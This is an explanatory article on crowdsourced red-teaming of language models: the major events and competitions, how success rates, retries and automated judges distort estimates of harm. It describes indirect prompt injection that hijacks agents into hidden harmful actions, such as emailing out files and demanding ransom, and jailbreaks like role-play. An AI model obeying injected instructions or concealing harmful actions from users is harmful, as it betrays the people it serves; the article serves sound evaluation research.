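# Inferring Systemic Model Harms from Crowdsourced Red-Team Conversations

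## Crowdsourced red teaming and the data it leaves

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour in order to find its flaws. A red teamer writes to the model as a user would, or plants text where the model will read it, and tries to obtain something the developer meant to prevent, such as an insult aimed at an ethnic group, another patient's medical record, or false advice about voting. The name comes from the military. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the United States armed forces used it for the enemy side in Cold War exercises. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House science office, points out that cybersecurity had relied on outside red teams for years before AI developers did.

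AI companies do much of their red teaming in private. Crowdsourced red teaming opens the work to hundreds or thousands of outsiders, and the organisers keep their prompts and the models' answers. These collections range from a few thousand conversations to 1.8 million. Governments, companies and researchers treat them as evidence about the models, but the quality of that evidence depends heavily on whom the organisers recruited, what they asked for and what they rewarded.

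### Crowdwork, live events and prize competitions

Crowdwork means small paid tasks that people pick up through an online marketplace. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic used it to gather 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Most of the 324 workers, all in the United States, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 17 came from Upwork. Each worker wrote a line or two about the intended attack, then chatted with an AI assistant, with instructions to "make the AI behave badly". After every message the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a failure. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five such conversations.

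Anthropic's software assigned workers at random to one of twelve models (three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures) and did not tell them which. A gap between two models' results therefore cannot come from skilled attackers seeking out the weaker one. But random assignment does not make the attackers or their requests representative of ordinary use. The attacks were also spread unevenly, with nearly half (17,739) going to one model because Anthropic wanted training data from it.

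Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, whether or not their attacks worked. Some responded by reusing one template with a word or two changed.

The best-known live red-teaming event is the Generative Red Team Challenge, which SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organised in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Their Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with models from eight developers. Convention visitors queued for one of 156 laptops, and the organisers also brought 220 students and others from 18 states to take part. Everyone had 50 minutes and a list of 21 challenges. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of each one. Participants could try, for instance, to extract a hidden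 credit card number or get the model to claim that it was a licensed therapist. Successful submissions earned points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

Later live events changed the task. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes a November 2024 event in Singapore where participants looked for harms specific to particular cultures and languages, because most earlier red teaming had a Western focus. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the organisers at DEF CON that year moved away from hunting for one-off prompts and set up something closer to a realistic model evaluation.

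Online prize competitions last for weeks and pay cash for results. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on its competition of March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI companies sponsored. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The targets were agents, which are models with tools for taking actions such as looking up records or placing orders. The tools in the contest were simulated. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a rule, and participants tried to make the agent break it. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk that had to keep other patients' records from the current user.

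Participants could attack in the chat or by *indirect prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads as it works, such as an email or log file.

Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people won a share of the $171,800 in prizes. There were prizes for the number of different breaks, for speed, for being first to break a given model on a given behaviour, and for newcomers. The top five participants each had 924 unique breaks, so speed decided their order. This scoring gives participants who find a working attack a strong reason to try it immediately on other models and scenarios, which is very different from how crowdworkers on a fixed rate work.

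*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Arena competition, which dealt only with indirect injection and had 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. A successful attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no trace of it in the agent's reply to the user. Gray Swan gave the models different pseudonyms for each participant, so the model listed first was effectively random. Participants could still switch models at any time, which makes this weaker than Anthropic's random assignment.

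Governments have a practical reason to take part, because fixed test sets become outdated as attackers adapt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that live human attackers give a better idea of how a defence will hold up.

The newest contest has larger prizes and probably a narrower pool of participants. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a competition, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, that offered $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Developers have meanwhile begun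 to automate attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model trained for that purpose.

### The four main collections compared

The table compares the four collections described by Ganguli and colleagues, the DEF CON organisers, Zou and colleagues, and Dziemian and colleagues.

| | Anthropic crowdwork set, 2022 | DEF CON challenge, 2023 | UK AISI and Gray Swan agent competition, 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported March 2026 |
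|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 324 US workers from two crowdwork platforms | Convention visitors, plus students and community groups | Public online contest; almost 2,000 participants | Public online contest; 464 participants |
| Pay or prizes | $7.50–$9.50 per five conversations, or $20 an hour | Three graphics cards for the top scorers | $171,800 in cash prizes | $40,000 in cash prizes |
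| Task | Open-ended: get the assistant to say harmful things | As many of 21 set challenges as possible in 50 minutes | Make an agent break a stated rule, in 44 scenarios | Hijack an agent through material it reads, usually without the user noticing, in 41 scenarios |
| Targets | 12 models, assigned at random | Models from eight developers | 22 models under pseudonyms | 13 models under pseudonyms |
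| Size | 38,961 attempts | 17,469 attempts; 6,384 submissions | About 1.8 million attempts; about 62,000 successes | 271,588 attempts; 67,634 submissions; 8,648 successes |
| Released | The whole set, less conversations that a filter flagged for personal data | Conversations without the developers' names | 4,700 selected attacks, behind a private leaderboard; full attack data to sponsoring companies | Test environment and 95 attacks; full data to the UK and US government institutes |

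The bottom row shows the limits on what an outsider can check. Anyone can recount Anthropic's 38,961 attacks. The DEF CON organisers call their data "semi-public" in a transparency report, which is summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). For the two Arena competitions, which are far bigger and cover much newer models, the public has to rely on published totals.

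There are good reasons for the secrecy, since people could reuse any working attacks that were made public. But the few attacks that are published are not a representative sample. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on one open model, Qwen, and chose them because none worked on any closed model. The organisers of the 2025 competition selected its 4,700 attacks by filtering the successes with a stricter judge and then taking at most five for each pairing of a model with a scenario. Any failure rate computed from either dataset would reflect these selection rules.

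### What one record contains

A complete record includes a participant, a target model, a goal, the conversation turns and a verdict. Collections differ in how much of each part they preserve.

Anthropic's data identify each worker by an arbitrary number, which shows that about 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. The DEF CON data contain less information about participants. Before the event, the organisers announced in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* that people could return as often as they wished and that nobody would link their sessions. The overall winner entered five times.

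The target of an attack may include more than the named model. At DEF CON, some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a full service with extra safety layers around the model. The organisers then removed the labels. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers asked vendors to switch off such outer filters. Fredrikson says everything on the relaunched public Arena has its guardrails on. Successful attacks in these settings are therefore not equivalent, even when the underlying model is the same.

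Participants may set their own goal, as each Anthropic worker did in a short plan typed before starting, or the organisers may set it as a challenge or scenario with written criteria. The turns are the text exchanged. Most of Anthropic's conversations had one to four turns. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the attacker got a single insertion into a conversation the organisers had already written, and the record also covers what the agent did next, including its tool use.

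A *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic's workers judged their own attempts, and a separate model also scored every conversation for harmfulness. At DEF CON, a human panel judged the attempts. The 2025 agent competition used automated judges, and experts at the UK institute heard appeals. In the later Arena contest, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model graded its reply, though a few scenarios used only one of the two.

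An *attempt* is one conversation in which a participant tries to cause a failure, and a *submission* is an attempt that the participant chose to send for judging. The *attack success rate* is the number of successes divided by the number of either attempts or submissions, so the total used should be specified. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Anthropic's set has no submission step, since workers rated each conversation as they finished it, so its success rates can only be calculated from attempts.

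### Harm in one output and harm across many

Reviewing a single conversation can reveal some kinds of harm but not others. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor et al., 2022) distinguishes between instance harms and distributional harms. An *instance harm* can be identified from a single output, such as one containing a slur. A *distributional harm* is visible only in the pattern across many outputs. For example, the sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody by itself, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender, when the text doesn't indicate their gender, may still do harm in aggregate.

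For an instance harm, it makes sense to count bad outputs and try to reduce their number. Measuring a distributional harm requires comparing groups, usually by some average, and the unobjectionable outputs count as data along with the bad ones.

Red-teaming events are much better suited to finding instance harms. Participants win points for a conversation that a judge can read and pass, not for generating hundreds of unremarkable sentences about doctors. When Rauh and colleagues sorted existing tests by type of harm, they put an earlier collection of crowdworkers' adversarial chats under instance harm.

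The DEF CON organisers tried to go further with an "overcorrection" challenge, which asked participants to show that a model treated similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently, with both answers as proof. This compares only one pair of answers. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, a single mismatched pair may reflect chance rather than a consistent difference in how the model treats the two groups.

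A *systemic harm* is a harmful failure that recurs across users, wordings or settings. An instance harm can also be systemic. For example, if forty people get a model to produce a slur using fifty unrelated phrasings, each output is harmful on its own and the failure is also widespread. If the slur appears only once and nobody can reproduce it with the same phrasing, it is still an instance harm, but there is no reason yet to call it systemic.

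### A record of a search

The organisers of the DEF CON challenge wrote in their transparency report that collecting data at scale helps in "pinpointing systemic, vs low-likelihood, harms". ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* noted in its coverage of the report that single stories of chatbots going wrong don't show how common the problem is. Collecting thousands of conversations looks like a way to find out.

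But the participants were looking for failures. AI Village, one of the organising groups, says in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 event aimed to solve the "discovery problem", which is that developers cannot foresee every flaw, so other people should look for them. People looking for flaws try what they expect to work or what earns points. About 13% of the DEF CON conversations concerned a hidden credit card number because the organisers had made finding one a challenge. The figure is not evidence of how often customers try to get card numbers out of a chatbot.

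Participants also learn which attacks work and repeat them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model fails on an odd phrasing that appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A participant at an event finds the phrasing and sends 500 variations of it, all of which work. If the event collects 10,000 attempts in total, the success rate is at least 5%. Now suppose that the same model gives dangerous advice in response to one of every 200 ordinary questions about medicines, but no challenge mentions medicines and nobody asks about them. The collection contains no such failure, so its statistics make the odd phrasing look like the more common problem.

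Real collections can also err in both directions. Dziemian and colleagues caution that their success rates are not real-world attack frequencies because participants, unlike most real attackers, saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack. That is reasonable given what the participants knew, but the bound cannot cover attacks that none of the 464 participants thought of. Ganguli and colleagues found gaps of this kind in their own data. Anthropic's staff had found in informal testing that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful type of attack, but it was missing from all 38,961 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained on computer code.

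Each case lacks a link to the *deployment distribution* (the mix of users, requests and settings in real use) and to the *base rate* (how often the failure occurs in that mix). A searcher's transcript can prove that a failure is possible. It is still unclear what else we need to know about the search, the judging and ordinary use before a collection of such transcripts can support a claim about how often a model causes harm, to whom, and in what circumstances.

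## Stating the claim and choosing what to count

Evaluators need to write down the claim a rate is meant to support before calculating it, because the same transcripts can be enough to settle one claim and nearly useless for another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which covers data from AI systems in daily operation, recommends establishing what a measurement can support, and under which conditions and assumptions, before turning to the score.

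People use red-team collections to back five kinds of claim. Roughly in order of how much evidence they need, these are:

1. A failure is possible.
2. The failure recurs.
3. Model A fails more often than model B under the same attack effort.
4. The model treats one group of people worse than another.
5. The harm occurs at a given rate in ordinary use.

### What each claim needs beyond transcripts

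One transcript can show that a failure is possible if it comes with the rule that the output broke and a description of the system that produced it, including the model version and any filters around it. CAISI makes this kind of claim in reporting that attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. The claim would be true even if they had needed ten times as many attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) strongly criticizes the way researchers compare attack success rates, but it exempts red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". Finding a flaw that nobody had thought of is useful even without a success rate.

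To show that a failure recurs, researchers have to test the model again with other wordings or in other settings. In the Arena, the organisers ran each attack only once per model, and Dziemian and colleagues found that some successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a stricter test. Red teamers developed attacks on a random subset of tasks in a simulated office workspace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. It also worked in three other simulated environments. The target was a 2024 model, so the percentages are out of date, but holding tasks back is still good practice because when attackers adjust an attack until it works on one task, its success there is weak evidence about any other task.

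A comparison between two models needs equal attack effort, which open competitions rarely provide. In the Arena, attacks worked in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues point out that most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, which helps, but the attackers' skill and the time they spent may still have differed between models. Three models could not process images, so they faced 29 scenarios instead of 37, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave.

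The organisers also sent a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks to every model that could process them, which comes closer to testing the models with equal effort. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, so the large gap between them remains. But Gemini was no longer the weakest model, as Qwen3 VL failed 53% of the time and Nova 1 Premier 51%. Small differences in the original ranking, such as that between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), are much less reliable. Any comparison between two models also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both.

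Showing that a model treats one group worse requires matched requests that differ only in the group. Otherwise, differences between the attacks may explain the result. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this problem in studies that compare attack success rates across topics such as crime and adult content without checking that the prompts are equally difficult. The prompts on one topic may be much harder for the model to handle than those on another. Likewise, if participants wrote cleverer attacks about one religion than about another, the model would look more biased against the first even if it treated both alike.

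Estimating how often a harm occurs in ordinary use requires evidence from ordinary use. *AI Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that red teaming gives no direct insight into whether a flaw appears when people use a system normally. For that, NIST proposes field testing, in which large numbers of people use an application in realistic settings, which can show whether harm occurs, how often, and for whom. NIST's ARIA testing programme collects this evidence separately from red teaming.

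The ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025) shows how different the two activities are. Red teamers tried to make a meal-planning application suggest ingredients that the user could not eat, while field testers used the same application to plan a meal around their own dietary needs. On a ten-point risk scale, annotators' answers about broken guardrails scored 4.24 for the red teamers' conversations and 2.50 for the field testers'. The pilot was small, and these scores are not failure rates.

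An attack success rate doesn't show how often a model produces harmful outputs in ordinary use, because it is a share of attacks and most interactions are not attacks. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that automated attackers, which rewrite their prompts after each refusal, could still reliably break the best models. It argued that, with millions of interactions a day, a success rate of that size means a steady stream of harmful outputs. That may well be true, but the number of harmful outputs depends on how many of those interactions are attacks, which the test did not measure.

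### The quantity behind a success rate

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that someone wants a statistic to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues introduce the idea with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the trial, but to conclude that the new treatment is better, a doctor must also assume that other patients would respond similarly and that three-year survival matters more than, for instance, side effects or cost. Concluding that one model is safer than another because its attack success rate is lower requires the same two kinds of assumption.

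They propose that red teamers define the estimand through a *threat model*, which has three parts:

- The *success criteria* define which responses count as failures, such as the Arena's usual rule that the agent must also hide the harmful action.
- The *distribution of goals* defines what attackers want and in what proportions. It might consist of 70% attempts to steal data and 30% attempts to delete it.
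- The *conditions* cover everything else about the attack, such as what the attacker knows, how many tries they get, and how the developer has configured the model.

Once all three are specified, the simplest estimand is the probability Pr[s(R, P) = 1], where P is a goal picked at random from the distribution, R is the model's response under the stated conditions, and s is 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate estimates this probability.

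Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has no single attack success rate, because the rate depends heavily on test conditions. VentureBeat reports results from two settings. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection attack failed on all 200 attempts. When the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model version matters too. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, so the Arena's figures for older Claude models are already dated.

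According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. *Conceptual coherence* means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement. *Measurement validity* means that the rates measure those estimands, which requires test prompts that represent the intended goals and a judge who applies the intended criteria. Two rates can meet both requirements and still be uninformative about safety, for example if a red teamer defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus".

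Crowdsourced events often fail to specify the distribution of goals. Organisers write some scenarios, and participants decide how long to spend on each, so the overall success rate depends on what participants found interesting or profitable. In the Arena, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. If participants had spent more time on coding agents, the overall rate would probably have been lower, even with the same models.

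It also matters whether the claim covers only the tested scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions might have given a different result. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Another 100,000 attempts on the Arena's scenarios would therefore give a more precise rate for those scenarios, but would reveal little about agents doing other kinds of work.

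### Attempts, submissions and goals

The next choice is which total to divide by. The Arena's success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and both figures are correct. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. They presumably left out most of the obvious failures, so the 12.8% partly reflects how well they could recognise a success. It would rise if participants became pickier about what they submitted, even if the models stayed the same.

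The 3.2% figure is better for comparing models, and Dziemian and colleagues use attempts as the denominator for this purpose. But every attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure, including any successes that participants overlooked.

A third option is to count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5% of attempts and all 37 scenarios. A company that wants to know whether a determined attacker could eventually succeed will care more about the share of scenarios. But this share can only rise with more attempts, so it means little without the number of attempts.

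A *jailbreak* is a prompt or technique that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues note that, despite its name, the attack success rate in jailbreaking research is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Two reports could therefore give rates of 0.5% and 35% for the same model and the same data.

None of these totals reflects severity. CAISI tested five hijacking tasks and got an average success rate of 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average weights both equally. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since a low success rate on the worst task may matter more than a high one on the mildest.

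### How repeated tries raise the rate

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so an attacker who fails once can simply try again. Suppose that an attack has probability p of working on each try. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01, a single try works 1% of the time. With 392 tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, even though neither the attack nor the model has changed.

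The number 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and checked whether the most harmful-looking one was a success. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests. A rival method, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%, but it got only one response per request, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more effective.

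To find out what the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same 100 requests, collecting 49 responses to each request at every setting. In the larger of the two chat models they tested, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. This happened because randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the one-shot rate, but a small chance of success on each try can add up to a large chance over 49 tries.

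Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to an older Llama 2 model. They sent each request 50 times at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for a single try on the same model and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the apparent power of these methods may come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-many rate first show that the attack beats repeating the plain request.

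In the formula, p must be the probability for one particular goal. If goals differ in difficulty, using the average across them gives an answer that is too high. For example, two hypothetical models could both have a one-shot rate of 5%. The first fails 5% of the time on every goal, so after 100 tries at each goal, an attacker has achieved over 99% of them. The second fails half the time on a tenth of the goals and never on the others, so after 100 tries at each goal, the attacker has achieved 10% of them, and more tries won't raise that figure.

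Real models fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and 100 attempts, and CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times. The table compares these results with the formula's values when p is the average one-shot rate.

| Test | One try | Number of tries | Measured rate | Formula with average p |
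|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| CAISI, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is fairly close at ten tries but badly wrong at 100, because by then most of the easy goals have been achieved and the hard ones remain. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each goal its own success probability and assuming that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the success rate is then about 1 − c·N^(−a), where c and a are constants estimated from the data. When many goals have a success probability close to zero, a is small and the rate climbs slowly. With 100 tries per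 goal, their best method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They caution that the constants apply only to the goals, attack, model and judge in the test.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single try but better by 15 tries. Anyone claiming that one attack is stronger, or that one model is safer, therefore has to specify the number of tries.

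This is difficult with crowdsourced data, because participants retry as often as they like. The Arena's organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario before counting, so someone who sent the same text 20 times would add only one attempt to the total. The published figures therefore don't show how many tries a success took.

### Requests that were never harmful

A rate can be meaningless if the goals are wrong, even when the total is right and the number of tries is stated. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, models complied with many of these requests, and the success rate was between 80% and 94% in some categories, including adult content.

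Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some were allowed under any reasonable reading of the policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the requests asked only whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore call it misleading to conclude, as Chu and colleagues did, that political activities had the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

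Crowdsourced collections are open to the same error, especially when participants choose their own goals, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Someone has to check each goal against a written policy before counting a model's compliance as a failure. This check is needed even to claim only that a failure is possible, since a transcript in which a model gives advice about dating apps doesn't show a failure.

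## Deciding which conversations count as failures

Even when a goal clearly breaks a policy, someone still has to decide whether the model's response achieved it. A model asked for fake news might write a convincing story, an absurd one, or a convincing one with a note saying it is false. Any person or model that judges responses by giving a score also needs a cutoff for what counts as a failure.

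### Attackers and independent reviewers

Attackers know what they were trying to get, so they are well placed to judge whether they got it. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly rated their conversations 0 or 4 out of 4, and Ganguli and colleagues found that workers reported success in about 35% of them. But Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether workers who asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine could tell a working answer from a useless one.

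To see whether other people would agree with the attackers, Ganguli and colleagues hired reviewers to rate 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. They drew 500 at random from each of two large models, and three reviewers read each conversation. They measured agreement with *Fleiss's kappa*, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

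P is the share of rater pairs that agree. Pₑ is the share that would agree if everyone rated at random, using each score as often as the real raters did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues counted a 3 or 4 as a successful attack and anything lower as an unsuccessful one. Some of that rise comes from the statistic, which counts a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. Leaving out the attacker raised the figure again, to 0.55, so the reviewers agreed with one another more than they did with the attackers.

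Even a kappa of 0.55 leaves a lot of disagreement. If 35% of ratings were successes, two reviewers would agree 54.5% of the time by chance and about 80% of the time at that kappa, so they would still disagree on about one conversation in five.

### Programs and model judges

A program can judge a failure well when it is an action, because the agent either sent the email or didn't. Text is harder to judge, and the usual program looks for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a common list of 37 such phrases. A joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla contains none of them, so it counts as successful disinformation. The list includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer that contains either counts as a refusal.

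A model judge can take meaning into account, but its training may bias it in favour of some target models. Ganguli and colleagues rated each conversation by the worst harmlessness score their model judge gave in it. By this measure, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained those models to score well on the same kind of harmlessness model as the judge, so good scores were to be expected.

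Researchers often use a judge without specifying what it should count as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judge model to determine what was harmful.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight judges from these papers on the same outputs, so that only the judging could differ. They used 2,080 responses from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, under two attacks. The first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks. By these labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of those to Llama 3. The judges' estimates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

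Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was safer. OpenAI's moderation tool gave an attack success rate of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, although this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

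The two judges made different kinds of errors. OpenAI's tool received only the response and flagged 32 apparent refusals by Llama 3, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 real failures, and 14 of those were misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews.

The cutoff also mattered for one GPT-4o judge, which rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the maximum score gave 1.3%. Another GPT-4o prompt used a scale from 0 to 10, but its scores bunched at the two ends, so moving the cutoff barely changed the rate.

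Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. Wan and colleagues distinguish between doing what was asked and producing something that could cause harm. Their guideline depends on severity. For weapons or hacking, giving steps toward the goal counts as a failure even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, the response must plausibly cause harm. They did not count it as a failure when a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce. Another team could reasonably draw these lines elsewhere, and one person assigned the labels, so they are a reference point but not definitive.

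A difference of two or three percentage points in success rate is much more likely to depend on the judge than a large difference is. The second attack, which disabled refusal inside the model, had a success rate between 66% and 97% according to all eight judges, far above the other attack's.

### How judge errors shift a success rate

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that a judge flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Let a be the true failure rate. Real failures that the judge catches make up TPR × a of all conversations, and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − a). As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate that the judge reports is therefore, on average,

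observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures among the flagged conversations. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations are real failures, and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. This judge classifies about 95% of the conversations correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 real failures, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless conversations. The observed rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged conversations are real failures.

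The same arithmetic applies to the counts that Wan and colleagues published. The table uses their human labels as ground truth, which puts the real success rate at 4.6% (48 of 1,040).

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Observed rate | Flagged responses that were real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 69% |
| Refusal phrases | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% | 60% |
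| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 67% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 82% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 22% |

The GPT-4o judge without criteria missed 16 real failures and flagged 16 harmless responses, so its overall failure rate was exactly right, but only by luck. If someone used the flagged conversations to study what kinds of harm the model causes, a third of what they read would be harmless.

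Each time an attacker retries a request, the judge has another chance to wrongly flag a harmless response. If a model never fails and a judge wrongly flags one response in 1,000, with independent errors, an attacker who collects 1,000 responses to one request has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of any they tested, but the lowest once they multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that humans confirmed as harmful.

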